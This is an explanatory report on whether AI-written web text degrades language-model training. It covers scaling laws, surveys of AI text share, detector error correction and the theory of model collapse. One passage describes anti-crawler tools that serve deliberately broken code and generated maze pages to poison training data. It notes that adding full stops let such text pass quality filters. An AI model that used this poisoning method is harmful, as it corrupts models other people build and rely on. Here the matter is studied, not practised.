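# AI-generated text in training data and diminishing returns to data in AI scaling

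## What the claim says and the concepts it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted more and more text written by such models, and developers collect it along with other web text to train the next model. A common argument is that this loop will slow AI progress until it reaches a plateau, a long period in which capability stops rising or rises ever more slowly. Others instead expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do a growing part of AI research and progress speeds up.

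The argument is a chain of four links:

1. The share of web text that AI wrote keeps rising.
2. Each unit of training text then teaches a model less.
3. Each new generation of models then costs more for the same gain.
4. Progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, then flattens.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. The web could fill with AI text while training sets change little, because developers filter what they collect. The leading laboratories have also already gathered text from a web that people mostly wrote, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Models could learn less from the same amount of text without a new generation becoming more expensive, if cheaper chips or better training methods more than make up the difference. Companies could pay the higher costs and keep progress going. Benchmark scores could also level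 off for reasons unrelated to AI text. *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a forecast by the research institute Epoch AI that developers will run out of new text between 2026 and 2032, a shortage that would occur even if the web contained no AI text.

Yunzhen Feng, a doctoral student at New York University, told the same magazine that carelessly mixing real and synthetic text slows the improvement models normally get from growing. He said similar performance is still possible but takes "much more compute and much more money". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the degradation of models trained on model output as one explanation for why AI capability saturates, but does not discuss costs as a step between the two.

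### How the claim grew

The claim began as a narrower warning in *The Curse of Recursion*, a preprint that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues posted in May 2023. One of them, Ross Anderson, explained the worry in *Will GPT models choke on their own exhaust?* on Light Blue Touchpaper. He wrote that a music model trained on Mozart will produce something like Mozart without the sparkle, which he called Salieri. He then asked what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like if each model learned from the previous one's output.

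In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, July 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described "model collapse" as a two-stage process in which a model first loses rare content and later models converge on output that barely resembles the original data. They called the process inevitable and the defects irreversible. But they were writing about "indiscriminate" use of model output, and in their proofs each generation learned only from the one just before it. When they kept a tenth of the original data in their language-model experiment, they saw only minor degradation.

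Press coverage soon began to drop those conditions. Import AI, a newsletter that many AI researchers read, ran an early notice headlined *Synthetic data makes models stupid* (2023), though its text said only that "it seems like" enough synthetic data can break a model. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a Scientific American claim from the same year that AI text is poisonous "even in small quantities", and a Wall Street Journal comparison with inbreeding. Popular Science published *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* the week the Nature paper came out. Tom's Guide's headline *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* gives the strong popular form of the claim, that AI inevitably degrades by feeding on itself, although the article goes on to describe a fix. *What is model collapse?* (Gomstyn and Jonker, 2024), an explainer for IBM, did keep a condition, saying that models trained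 "solely" on their predecessors' output eventually become useless.

Researchers disputed the word "inevitably" almost immediately. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, finds that error stays bounded when synthetic text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) traces collapse to unstable data sources and finds that some models avoid it even when trained only on synthetic data. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the Nature paper, told Communications of the ACM that collapse deserves attention but is not the imminent disaster that some news coverage described.

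Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. In one case, a team trained an image generator on its own output, and the generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because they counted any rise in error, while Gerstgrasser's group said the same result was not collapse because the error had not grown without limit.

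The four-link argument depends more on how performance changes with data than on whether that change is called collapse. A permanent doubling of error would be serious even if error did not keep growing. The definition that best fits the argument is a change in the relation between the amount of training data and performance. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the catastrophic version, but they say that such a change may happen and that its precise nature under realistic conditions is unknown. Rebuttals of the popular version therefore neither confirm nor refute the slower one. A March 2026 blog post quoted by Mind Matters likens this slower process to photocopying a photocopy, until the text reads well but "carries less information per sentence".

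### Tokens, training and loss

Models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Loss measures the model's prediction error on text held out from training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 1.97 is about what a model would get if it always divided its probability equally among seven tokens, one of which was correct.

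Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They may train it on example answers, and they use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore learns from text it wrote, which is a reason to doubt that AI text harms a model simply by being AI text. Because post-training can also raise benchmark scores, they can keep rising even as pretraining yields less.

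### Why returns diminish even with perfect data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses. It bears the name of Chinchilla, the larger model they built to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains because people can continue the same sentence in many ways. A/N^α is the added loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

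The published constants need correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With those constants, the data penalty falls as follows when only the number of tokens changes:

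| Training tokens | Data penalty, B/D^β | Reduction from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | – |
| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 0.019 |
| 4 trillion | 0.051 | 0.015 |
| 8 trillion | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 16 trillion | 0.031 | 0.009 |

Under a power law, each doubling of the data removes the same proportion of the remaining penalty, here about 22%, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before. Going from one trillion tokens to two takes one trillion new tokens and lowers the loss by 0.019. Going from eight trillion to sixteen takes eight trillion new tokens and lowers it by 0.009, so each new token reduces the loss about a seventeenth as much. Nothing in the table involves AI text. The formula predicts diminishing returns even for clean data that the model reads once, so falling returns alone don't show that AI text is the cause.

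The exponent β determines how much more data is needed to reduce the data penalty. Halving the penalty takes 6.7 times as many tokens with the corrected β, and 11.4 times as many with the original fit's value of 0.2849. The computation required grows even faster, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations and a developer has to enlarge the model along with the data. With the corrected constants, halving the part of the loss above E takes about fifty times the computation.

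*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the difference in size grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget. Many developers train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The formula also predicts only loss, and a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in benchmark scores.

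### Three ways model output enters training

Web contamination is AI-written or AI-edited text that enters training data unlabelled with the rest of the web, without anyone choosing it. The text may come from another company's model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies how different models unintentionally learn from one another through shared data. Gal observed that people do not post everything their chatbot produces and tend to drop what is false or senseless, so some selection does occur. It is unclear how strong this filter is on a web full of automatically published pages.

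Developers can also have a model rewrite human documents, for instance by turning a forum thread into questions and answers. The facts still come from the human source, but the model rewords them and may introduce errors.

The remaining route uses a verifier, meaning anything outside the generating model that accepts or rejects its output, such as a proof checker, a software test or a human judge. A model may write a hundred candidate proofs of which three are valid, and the developer trains on those three. The checker has added information about which proofs are valid, which the model did not reliably have. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that self-training alone will produce no intelligence explosion, but grants that a model gets a real signal of improvement when it writes faster code and runs it against a trusted performance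 test. A model grading its own prose is a weaker case. Feng has tried this and reports that the results vary, and that they improve when other models, human assessors or fixed rules are also used.

Rewritten text and verified text are both deliberate synthetic data. Experiments on either provide little evidence about the effects of unselected AI-generated text that enters training data from the web. People who make the popular argument often conflate the deliberate kind with the unselected kind.

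### Dilution and distortion

AI text can harm a training set by diluting it. A diluting token teaches the model nothing new, like the thousandth rewording of the same hotel description. In the formula, dilution replaces D with a smaller number of effective tokens, which is the number of fresh human tokens that would have taught the model as much. If half of the 1.4 trillion tokens Chinchilla was trained on had taught it nothing new, the data penalty under the corrected constants would rise from 0.075 to 0.097, and the total loss from about 1.97 to 2.00. The developer could undo the damage by collecting twice as many tokens of the same mixture and paying to train on them. This adds a real expense, but dilution doesn't change the shape of the curve relating loss to data. Dilution stops progress from data only if the supply of fresh text also stops growing.

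Distortion is worse because adding more distorted text makes the model better at predicting the wrong thing. A distorting token trains the model on something false, such as an invented court case, or something too narrow, such as medical text that omits rare diseases. The model's loss on human text then approaches a floor above E, however many such tokens are added. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) defines synthetic data as any data whose distribution deviates from that of real data, and derives a lasting penalty from that deviation. Distortion is also harder to notice because, as Schaeffer and colleagues stress, a model's average loss can hold steady while its performance on rare cases declines.

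AI-generated text presumably both dilutes and distorts training data, in proportions that vary by source. The proportions matter a good deal for the argument because dilution mostly raises costs, while distortion can produce a plateau by itself.

### The other "contamination"

Machine-learning researchers also say "contamination" when benchmark questions or answers have got into the training data. This report calls that test leakage to distinguish it from web contamination, which the four-link argument predicts will make models less able. Test leakage makes models look more able than they are, since a model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. A single web page can contribute to both problems if a chatbot wrote it and it reproduces an exam question. By raising scores, leakage can hide a real slowdown. It can also push a benchmark towards its maximum early, after which scores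 flatten regardless of how the models' abilities change.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Measurements of the web can show how much AI text is available to collect, but a web crawl is only the raw material for a training set. Mathematical results can identify the conditions under which loss grows, levels off or stays the same, but not whether real training meets those conditions. Training experiments come closest to testing whether models learn less per token from AI text, since a researcher can change the text and hold everything else constant, but results from a small model may not apply to a large one. Cost accounts can show that each generation is becoming more expensive, but the power law predicts rising costs even without AI text, so attributing the increase to AI text also requires evidence from the experiments. Benchmark records bear directly on whether progress has flattened,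 provided that scores still have room to rise and the answers have not leaked. Growth models take assumptions about all of these factors and calculate whether progress would level off or accelerate, so they are mainly useful for finding which assumption the answer depends on.

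## Measurements of how much web text AI has written

Estimates of how much web text AI wrote or edited in 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 74%. They differ mostly because researchers count different things. Researchers cannot look up who wrote a page, so they use a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote or revised the text.

The largest survey uses Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large sample of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text in training sets. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, ran two AI-text detectors on them and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 23.6% of such pages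 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The growth was uneven. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when well-linked sites link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, a few hundred domains such as the Internet Archive and Harvard. It appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least central sites, which were mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Language made about as much difference: 32.8% of pages only in English contained AI text, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% for commercial .com addresses and 5.8% for .gov addresses.

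A smaller survey of the same archive gave a much lower figure. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots and scored them with Open Pangram, one of the two detectors in the larger survey. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%.

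Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new pages. They took monthly samples from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, used the oldest saved copy of each page, and scored its longest paragraph with Pangram v3, a commercial detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of new English sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

Two marketing companies have published higher numbers. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite reported that nearly half of new English-language articles were written mainly by AI, and that this share stayed roughly level for the five quarters from early 2025 to early 2026. Ahrefs reported in 2025 that 74.2% of new pages contained AI-generated material, a figure that Satharasi and Iyengar (2025) cite in *Future of AI Models*.

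Common Crawl misses much of social media because its crawler cannot read pages behind logins or on sites that block it. In *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli searched 51 Reddit communities for machine-written comments posted from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment only if it had at least 250 tokens and their detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being machine-written. Few comments met that standard, although the share peaked at 8.5% in one community in February 2023. Such a strict standard misses many machine-written comments, so the result is best read as a minimum.

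### Why the figures differ

| Survey | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, of any age, August 2026 | 24%, corrected for detector error |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10%, uncorrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35%, uncorrected |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35%, uncorrected |
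| Graphite | New English articles that AI mainly wrote, early 2026 | About half |
| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI text, 2025 | 74% |

The most important difference is the age of the pages. A Common Crawl snapshot includes pages that people wrote many years ago, while a month's new pages do not. If 40% of new pages contain AI text, and pages from the AI era make up half of a snapshot, then the snapshot's share is 20%. This difference can reconcile the two Pew figures. If 35% of recent pages and about 1% of older ones are flagged, an overall figure of 10% means that recent pages make up about a quarter of the snapshot, which seems low. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, as Pew Research Center acknowledges, and dated pages may well contain more AI text than undated ones.

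The measurements of existing pages and of new articles are not fully consistent. If AI's share of new pages stays constant, its share of all pages should rise towards that level more and more slowly, because the existing pages increasingly resemble the new ones. Graphite's series for new articles has been level since early 2025, yet over nearly the same period AI's share of the pages in Common Crawl grew faster than before. Perhaps AI text has levelled off in articles but is still spreading through product pages and small-business sites. Owners may also be using AI to rewrite old pages. The Common Crawl data clearly support the claim that AI's share of the web keeps rising, but the data on new articles do not.

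Surveys of articles also leave out many short pages, which appear less likely to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, compared with 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150.

The surveys also differ in how much AI involvement they count. Ahrefs counts a page if any of it is AI-generated, so its 74% includes a journalist's report with one machine-written paragraph. Graphite counts only pages that AI mainly wrote. The other web surveys combine fully generated and edited text, and their detectors cannot separate the two cleanly. In a test on essays with a known share of model-written text, the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the essays in which the model had written less than a quarter of the text. A person may have supplied every fact on a page with so little AI text, and the page could be nearly as useful for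 training as an ordinary human-written one. None of these percentages therefore measures the share of web text that contains nothing new.

### Correcting for detector error

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human pages that it leaves unflagged. The flagged share of a sample is therefore a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

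flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Visokay and colleagues measured specificity on pages from before 2022. Language models had written almost nothing on the web by then, so nearly every flag was a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages, which gives a specificity of 0.955. Its sensitivity was about 0.725 on collections of English texts that were known to be AI-generated and that it had not seen in training.

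Suppose this detector flags 250 of 1,000 English pages. The corrected share is (0.25 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.205 / 0.68, or about 30%. If 300 of the pages contain AI text, the detector catches about 218 of them and misses 82. It also wrongly flags about 32 of the 700 human pages, for a total of 250. The corrected share is higher than 25% because the detector misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones. When AI text is rare, false alarms outnumber misses, and a flagged share of 5% corrects to less than 1%.

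Error rates vary so much between kinds of page that no single correction works for the whole web. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of the old pages that combined English with another language, and these bilingual pages make up a quarter of the current sample. If that error rate still holds, and 20% of bilingual pages really contain AI text, about three in five flags on them are false. In languages other than English, the problem is missed AI text. The detector caught only 36% of the AI texts in a multilingual test set. At that rate, a flagged share of 6% would mean a true share of about 17%, even with no false alarms, or 12% if the real sensitivity were 50%. The AI texts in that test set came from models from around 2023, and the set doesn't include French, Spanish or Japanese, so the estimate for non-English pages is much less secure than the English one.

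The detector's error rates may have changed since 2022, which is a harder problem. A newer model may write in a way that the detector misses, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it. No researcher has a sample of recent web pages whose authorship is known, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false alarms. Visokay and colleagues assume that error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, their estimate stays between 22.3% and 24.2% when they vary other parts of the model. With no shift, it is 27.7%, but that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, and the final share ranged from 9% to 22% depending on the amount of drift. They could not tell from the data which version was right. Their published 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore much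 narrower than the real uncertainty.

The 24% figure comes mostly from one detector, Open Pangram. The second detector, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, so its errors should differ from Open Pangram's. But it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent snapshots, and it was barely better than chance on web pages. Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram, and Dolezal and colleagues used a commercial model from the company that makes it, so agreement among these surveys is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be.

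### Why one archive yields both 10% and 24%

The gap between the two Common Crawl surveys is wider for English pages alone than in their headline figures. The Pew sample contains only English pages, and Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's. The two snapshots were taken a month apart.

Correcting the Pew figure for detector errors closes only a small part of the gap. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages in the Pew sample from before ChatGPT. If it has that false-alarm rate and catches 72.5% of AI pages, a flagged share of 10% corrects to about 13%. The corrected share would reach 33% only if the detector caught about 28% of AI pages. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial model Pangram 3.3 and got similar totals. This makes such a low detection rate less likely but doesn't rule it out, because detectors from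 one company tend to miss the same texts.

The choice of pages explains more. Visokay and colleagues discarded every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of the pages in the archive. If the discarded English pages contained no detectable AI text, 33% of the remaining pages would be 19% of the total. Visokay and colleagues also gave the detector only the main text, while the Pew researchers gave it the full body text, which normally includes menus and footers that could hide an AI-written passage.

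Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without this extraction. Pew's 10% lies below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it, and the gap of 3 to 9 points remains unexplained. The detector's settings are a likely cause. The Pew researchers chose a cut-off that matched the commercial model, while Visokay and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. That setting flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022 in their sample, compared with about 1% in the Pew sample.

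For the four-link argument, there is good evidence that AI text is increasing, but weaker evidence for how much of it there is. In the Pew sample, the share of .com pages flagged rose from 1.6% in the first half of 2023 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026, with the same detector and cut-off throughout. Any claim that depends on a particular level has to allow for an uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

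### Whether AI text is less varied or less accurate

The amount of AI text on the web doesn't by itself show that such text is poor training material. Dolezal and colleagues tested several common complaints about AI text by checking whether certain properties of new pages changed as the monthly share of AI text rose.

One study found that web pages were more similar in meaning when AI had written a larger share of them. The researchers converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together, and measured the average similarity between pages. Similarity rose with the AI share, with a correlation of 0.47. This is weak evidence that AI text caused the rise, since anything else that grew over the three years studied would also correlate with similarity. A direct comparison is more convincing, as AI pages were 33% more similar to one another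 than other pages were, though average similarity was low in both groups (0.070 against 0.053).

To test accuracy, the researchers had a language model extract factual claims from the pages and asked 50 people to check them against reliable sources. The share of false claims did not rise with the share of AI text. The researchers also found no significant loss of variety in writing style and no sign that individual pages had become more repetitive, which they measured by how much a file-compression program could shrink each page.

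These results fit dilution better than distortion. They show pages becoming more alike, which means a model learns less per token, but not a rise in false claims, from which it would learn errors. But the tests are fairly weak. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, and the one for style was 0.24, in the direction the complaint implies. The fact-checking also covered only claims that people could verify, so it could not detect the disappearance of rare subjects, the form of distortion the model-collapse papers emphasise.

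### How much of it reaches a training set

A developer who downloads a recent Common Crawl snapshot starts with roughly the shares above and then changes them. Training sets consist of tokens, and long pages supply most of them. If long, medium and short pages average 800, 220 and 100 words, then by Visokay and colleagues' estimates for each length, pages with AI text would make up about 28% of the words in the August 2026 snapshot, compared with 24% of its pages. The share of words written by a model would be lower, because people wrote part of many of those pages.

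The mix of old and new text affects the share more. If a developer combined all 71 snapshots since 2019 in equal amounts, only about 6% of pages would contain AI text, because most snapshots date from before AI text was common. Adding books, older archives and licensed collections would lower the share further. The share is highest for developers who need recent text, for example to teach a model about current events.

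Filtering can raise or lower the share of pages written by AI. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), developers usually extract the main text from each page, identify its language, apply rules about text quality and remove near-duplicates. Some then add a trained classifier that scores quality. Keeping only English pages, with no other filtering, raises the AI share from 24% to 33%.

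AI text is most common on obscure sites, but filtering out those sites would lower the AI share only from 24% to about 18%. The two least central groups of sites account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, but they also hold about 70% of pages, so dropping them would discard most of the archive. The AI share on the remaining sites also rose by 16 points, from about 2%.

Deduplication probably also does little to remove AI-written text. It removes pages that share most of their wording, which catches copied spam but misses a model's rewordings of the same content.

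Quality filters can raise or lower the share of pages with AI text, depending on how often they keep those pages compared with human ones. If 24% of pages contain AI text, a filter that keeps half of them and a quarter of the others raises the share to 39%. Swapping those two rates lowers it to 14%. AI prose would seem to have an advantage because it is fluent and well punctuated, while many human pages contain fragments, lists and misspellings.

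Zhang and colleagues found evidence that surface form can decide whether text passes a filter. They tested the output of tools that website owners use against AI companies' crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, serves code with deliberate mistakes. Invented facts, misused functions or broken logic appeared in 66.5% of its samples, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering procedure for code, almost the same as the 95.0% for real code. Other tools trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of that text passed a text filter, but 91.9% passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

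Researchers found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a public training set. These are tiny amounts compared with the billions of pages in Common Crawl. The experiments concern sabotage and do not measure how much ordinary AI text survives filtering, but they give reason to doubt that a quality filter will remove text just because it is wrong or machine-written.

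A developer can also use a detector as a filter. At the English error rates above, removing every page that Open Pangram flags would reduce the AI share of English-only pages from 33% to about 12%, but would also remove 4.5% of the human pages. The remaining AI text would be the hardest for the detector to identify, and may or may not be the least harmful.

### The projection for 2035

Satharasi and Iyengar predict that AI models will collapse around 2035, when they expect "90% saturation". This is easy to misread as a forecast that AI will have written 90% of the web. Their calculation contains no measurement of AI text. They took English Wikipedia pages from Common Crawl for 2013 to 2025, converted them to embeddings and calculated the average similarity between pages in each year. They then fitted a curve to the results:

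similarity = 0.35 + 0.0935 × (1 − e^(−0.1029 × (year − 2013)))

The similarity curve starts at 0.35 in 2013 and levels off at 0.4435. The "90%" refers to the point nine-tenths of the way between those values, about 0.434. The curve is already at 0.416 in 2025, so the predicted rise over the decade before the collapse is less than 0.02, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

The timing also fits poorly with AI text as the cause. By 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, the curve has already risen 60% of the way to its ceiling. It rises fastest in 2013 and more slowly every year after, while the web had almost no AI text before 2022 and AI text has spread faster since. Satharasi and Iyengar attribute the early rise to older language software that websites used for translation and summaries, though they did not test this. A change in which articles the crawler copied could produce the same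 pattern, and they acknowledge that the number of pages varied from year to year. They also describe selecting pages by a Wikipedia address ending in ".com", but Wikipedia's articles are under ".org", so it is unclear which pages they compared.

Satharasi and Iyengar trained no models, so they did not show that models trained on text with an average similarity of 0.434 fail while models trained on text at 0.416 do not. Without that evidence, even an accurate forecast of similarity could not predict when models will collapse. They call their estimate preliminary, and it gives no usable date for when AI text will dominate the web or damage the models trained on it.

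## Mathematical results on models trained on model output

Researchers have worked out the exact effects of training on model output only for models far simpler than a language model, such as a bell curve, a table of counts or a linear formula. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) sorts this work into training only on synthetic data, training with continued access to real data, and training on a contaminated mixture. Most results concern synthetic data alone, which least resembles a real training set.

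### Training only on the previous model's output

A Gaussian, or bell curve, has a mean and a variance, which measures its spread. Suppose a model estimates both from n samples and generates n new samples, and the next model learns only from those. The standard method of estimation, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. For a Gaussian, it sets the mean to the sample average x̄ and the variance to

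s² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

If the samples come from a Gaussian with variance σ², their average squared distance from the true mean is σ² in expectation. But s² measures distance from x̄, which lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. The expected squared gap between x̄ and the true mean is σ²/n, so

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (n − 1)/n

The next model samples from this narrower curve and loses the same proportion of the variance. After t generations of n samples each, the expected variance is ((n − 1)/n)^t times the original. With 100 samples per generation, it falls by 1% each time and halves after 69 generations. The mean also drifts, and its expected squared drift equals the variance lost. Eventually the model produces almost the same number every time, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

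Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the shrinkage in expectation but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this corrected estimate, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the starting value. Over many generations the variance therefore shrinks in almost every run, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant.

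Variance is lost slowly when samples are plentiful. With a trillion samples, the expected loss per generation would be one trillionth of the variance. Sampling error does serious damage only when a model has few examples of something it has to learn, as with rare content.

In a simple case, each model records how often each of many distinct items occurs in n independent draws from the previous model. An item with probability p is missing from all n draws with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1/1,000 and n is 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the item is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so no later model can produce it. The probability that the item has disappeared rises to 53% by the second generation, 73% by the fifth and 84% by the tenth. An item ten times as common is missing from the first 1,000 draws only about once in 23,000 attempts.

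The claim that a lost item never returns assumes a model that gives unseen items zero probability. Neural networks give some probability to text they have never seen, so they can recreate lost items but also invent false ones. Shumailov and colleagues separate such errors from sampling error, attributing some to a model too limited to represent the data and others to an imperfect training procedure. Their proof for distinct items assumes that neither kind occurs.

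Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, extended the argument to exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the Gaussian and the coin toss. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time but the first model's sample contains 70% heads, the second model estimates 70% and samples from that. Sampling errors average zero, so the expected next estimate always equals the current one, which makes the sequence of estimates a martingale. The estimate keeps moving at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays because every toss is the same. Since the expected value has to remain 60%, there is a 60% chance that the model ends up producing only heads and a 40% chance that it ends up producing only tails.

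Jangjoo and colleagues also found that variety disappears faster in models with more parameters and more slowly with more samples per generation. This suggests that the number of samples per parameter matters more than the raw number of samples. But they caution that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the one their mathematics covers.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

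Developers normally keep their old training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared training each model only on the newest data (replacement) with training it on all the data so far (accumulation). They used linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of d input variables. They fitted the first model to T real examples whose outputs contained random noise of variance σ². That model then generated new outputs for the same T sets of inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and they used these new examples in training the next model.

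Let eₙ be the error that the noise in generation n adds to the weights. If each generation discards the earlier data, its weights are the previous weights plus eₙ. The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error of generation n's predictions is

replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

An earlier paper by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had derived this formula. If the developer keeps all the data, the new weights are the average of the fits to n equally large batches. The n − 1 older batches average to the previous weights, and the newest batch gives the previous weights plus eₙ. The overall average therefore moves by only eₙ/n, which contributes 1/n² as much squared error:

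accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the developer discards old data but generates a new synthetic set each time that is as large as the accumulated set would have been. Error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which rises slowly but without limit.

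The table shows each error as a multiple of the first model's error. For comparison, the last column shows training on an equally large set of real data, with d = 100 and T = 1,101.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing sets | Accumulation | Equally large real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.009 |

Accumulating data keeps error from growing without limit, but the hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first and its error is still 63% higher. With real data instead, its error would be about 180 times lower. The theorem therefore counters the claim that models become useless, but it gives developers no reason to expect that more generated data will produce a better model.

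The proof also assumes that the true relationship is linear, the inputs are independent and equally variable, and each generation keeps the original data. Under these assumptions, the synthetic data contain random errors but no systematic ones beyond those inherited from earlier fits. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* lists proofs that mixing real and synthetic data reduces collapse in several other model classes, including Gaussian models, kernel methods and softmax classifiers.

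A developer who keeps no old data can still limit the error by generating enough new data each time. In the linear case, the synthetic set must grow somewhat faster than in proportion to the generation number. Much more data is needed if each generation also adds a small systematic error in the same direction. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The synthetic set must then grow at least as fast as the square of the generation number, and growing somewhat faster than the square is enough. The tenth generation would need more than 100 times as much data as the first.

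### Missing rare content and the scaling law

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how losing rare content changes the relation between the amount of training data and error. They assumed that items follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, so the i-th most common item has probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Their simplest learner memorises the correct answer to every item in its training data and fails on every other item.

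From T real examples, such a learner sees most items down to about rank T^(1/β). Its error is the total probability of the items it hasn't seen, which falls roughly as T^(−(1−1/β)). This is a power law, like the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula. If the learner instead trains on AI text that contains nothing rarer than rank k, its error becomes approximately

T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1))

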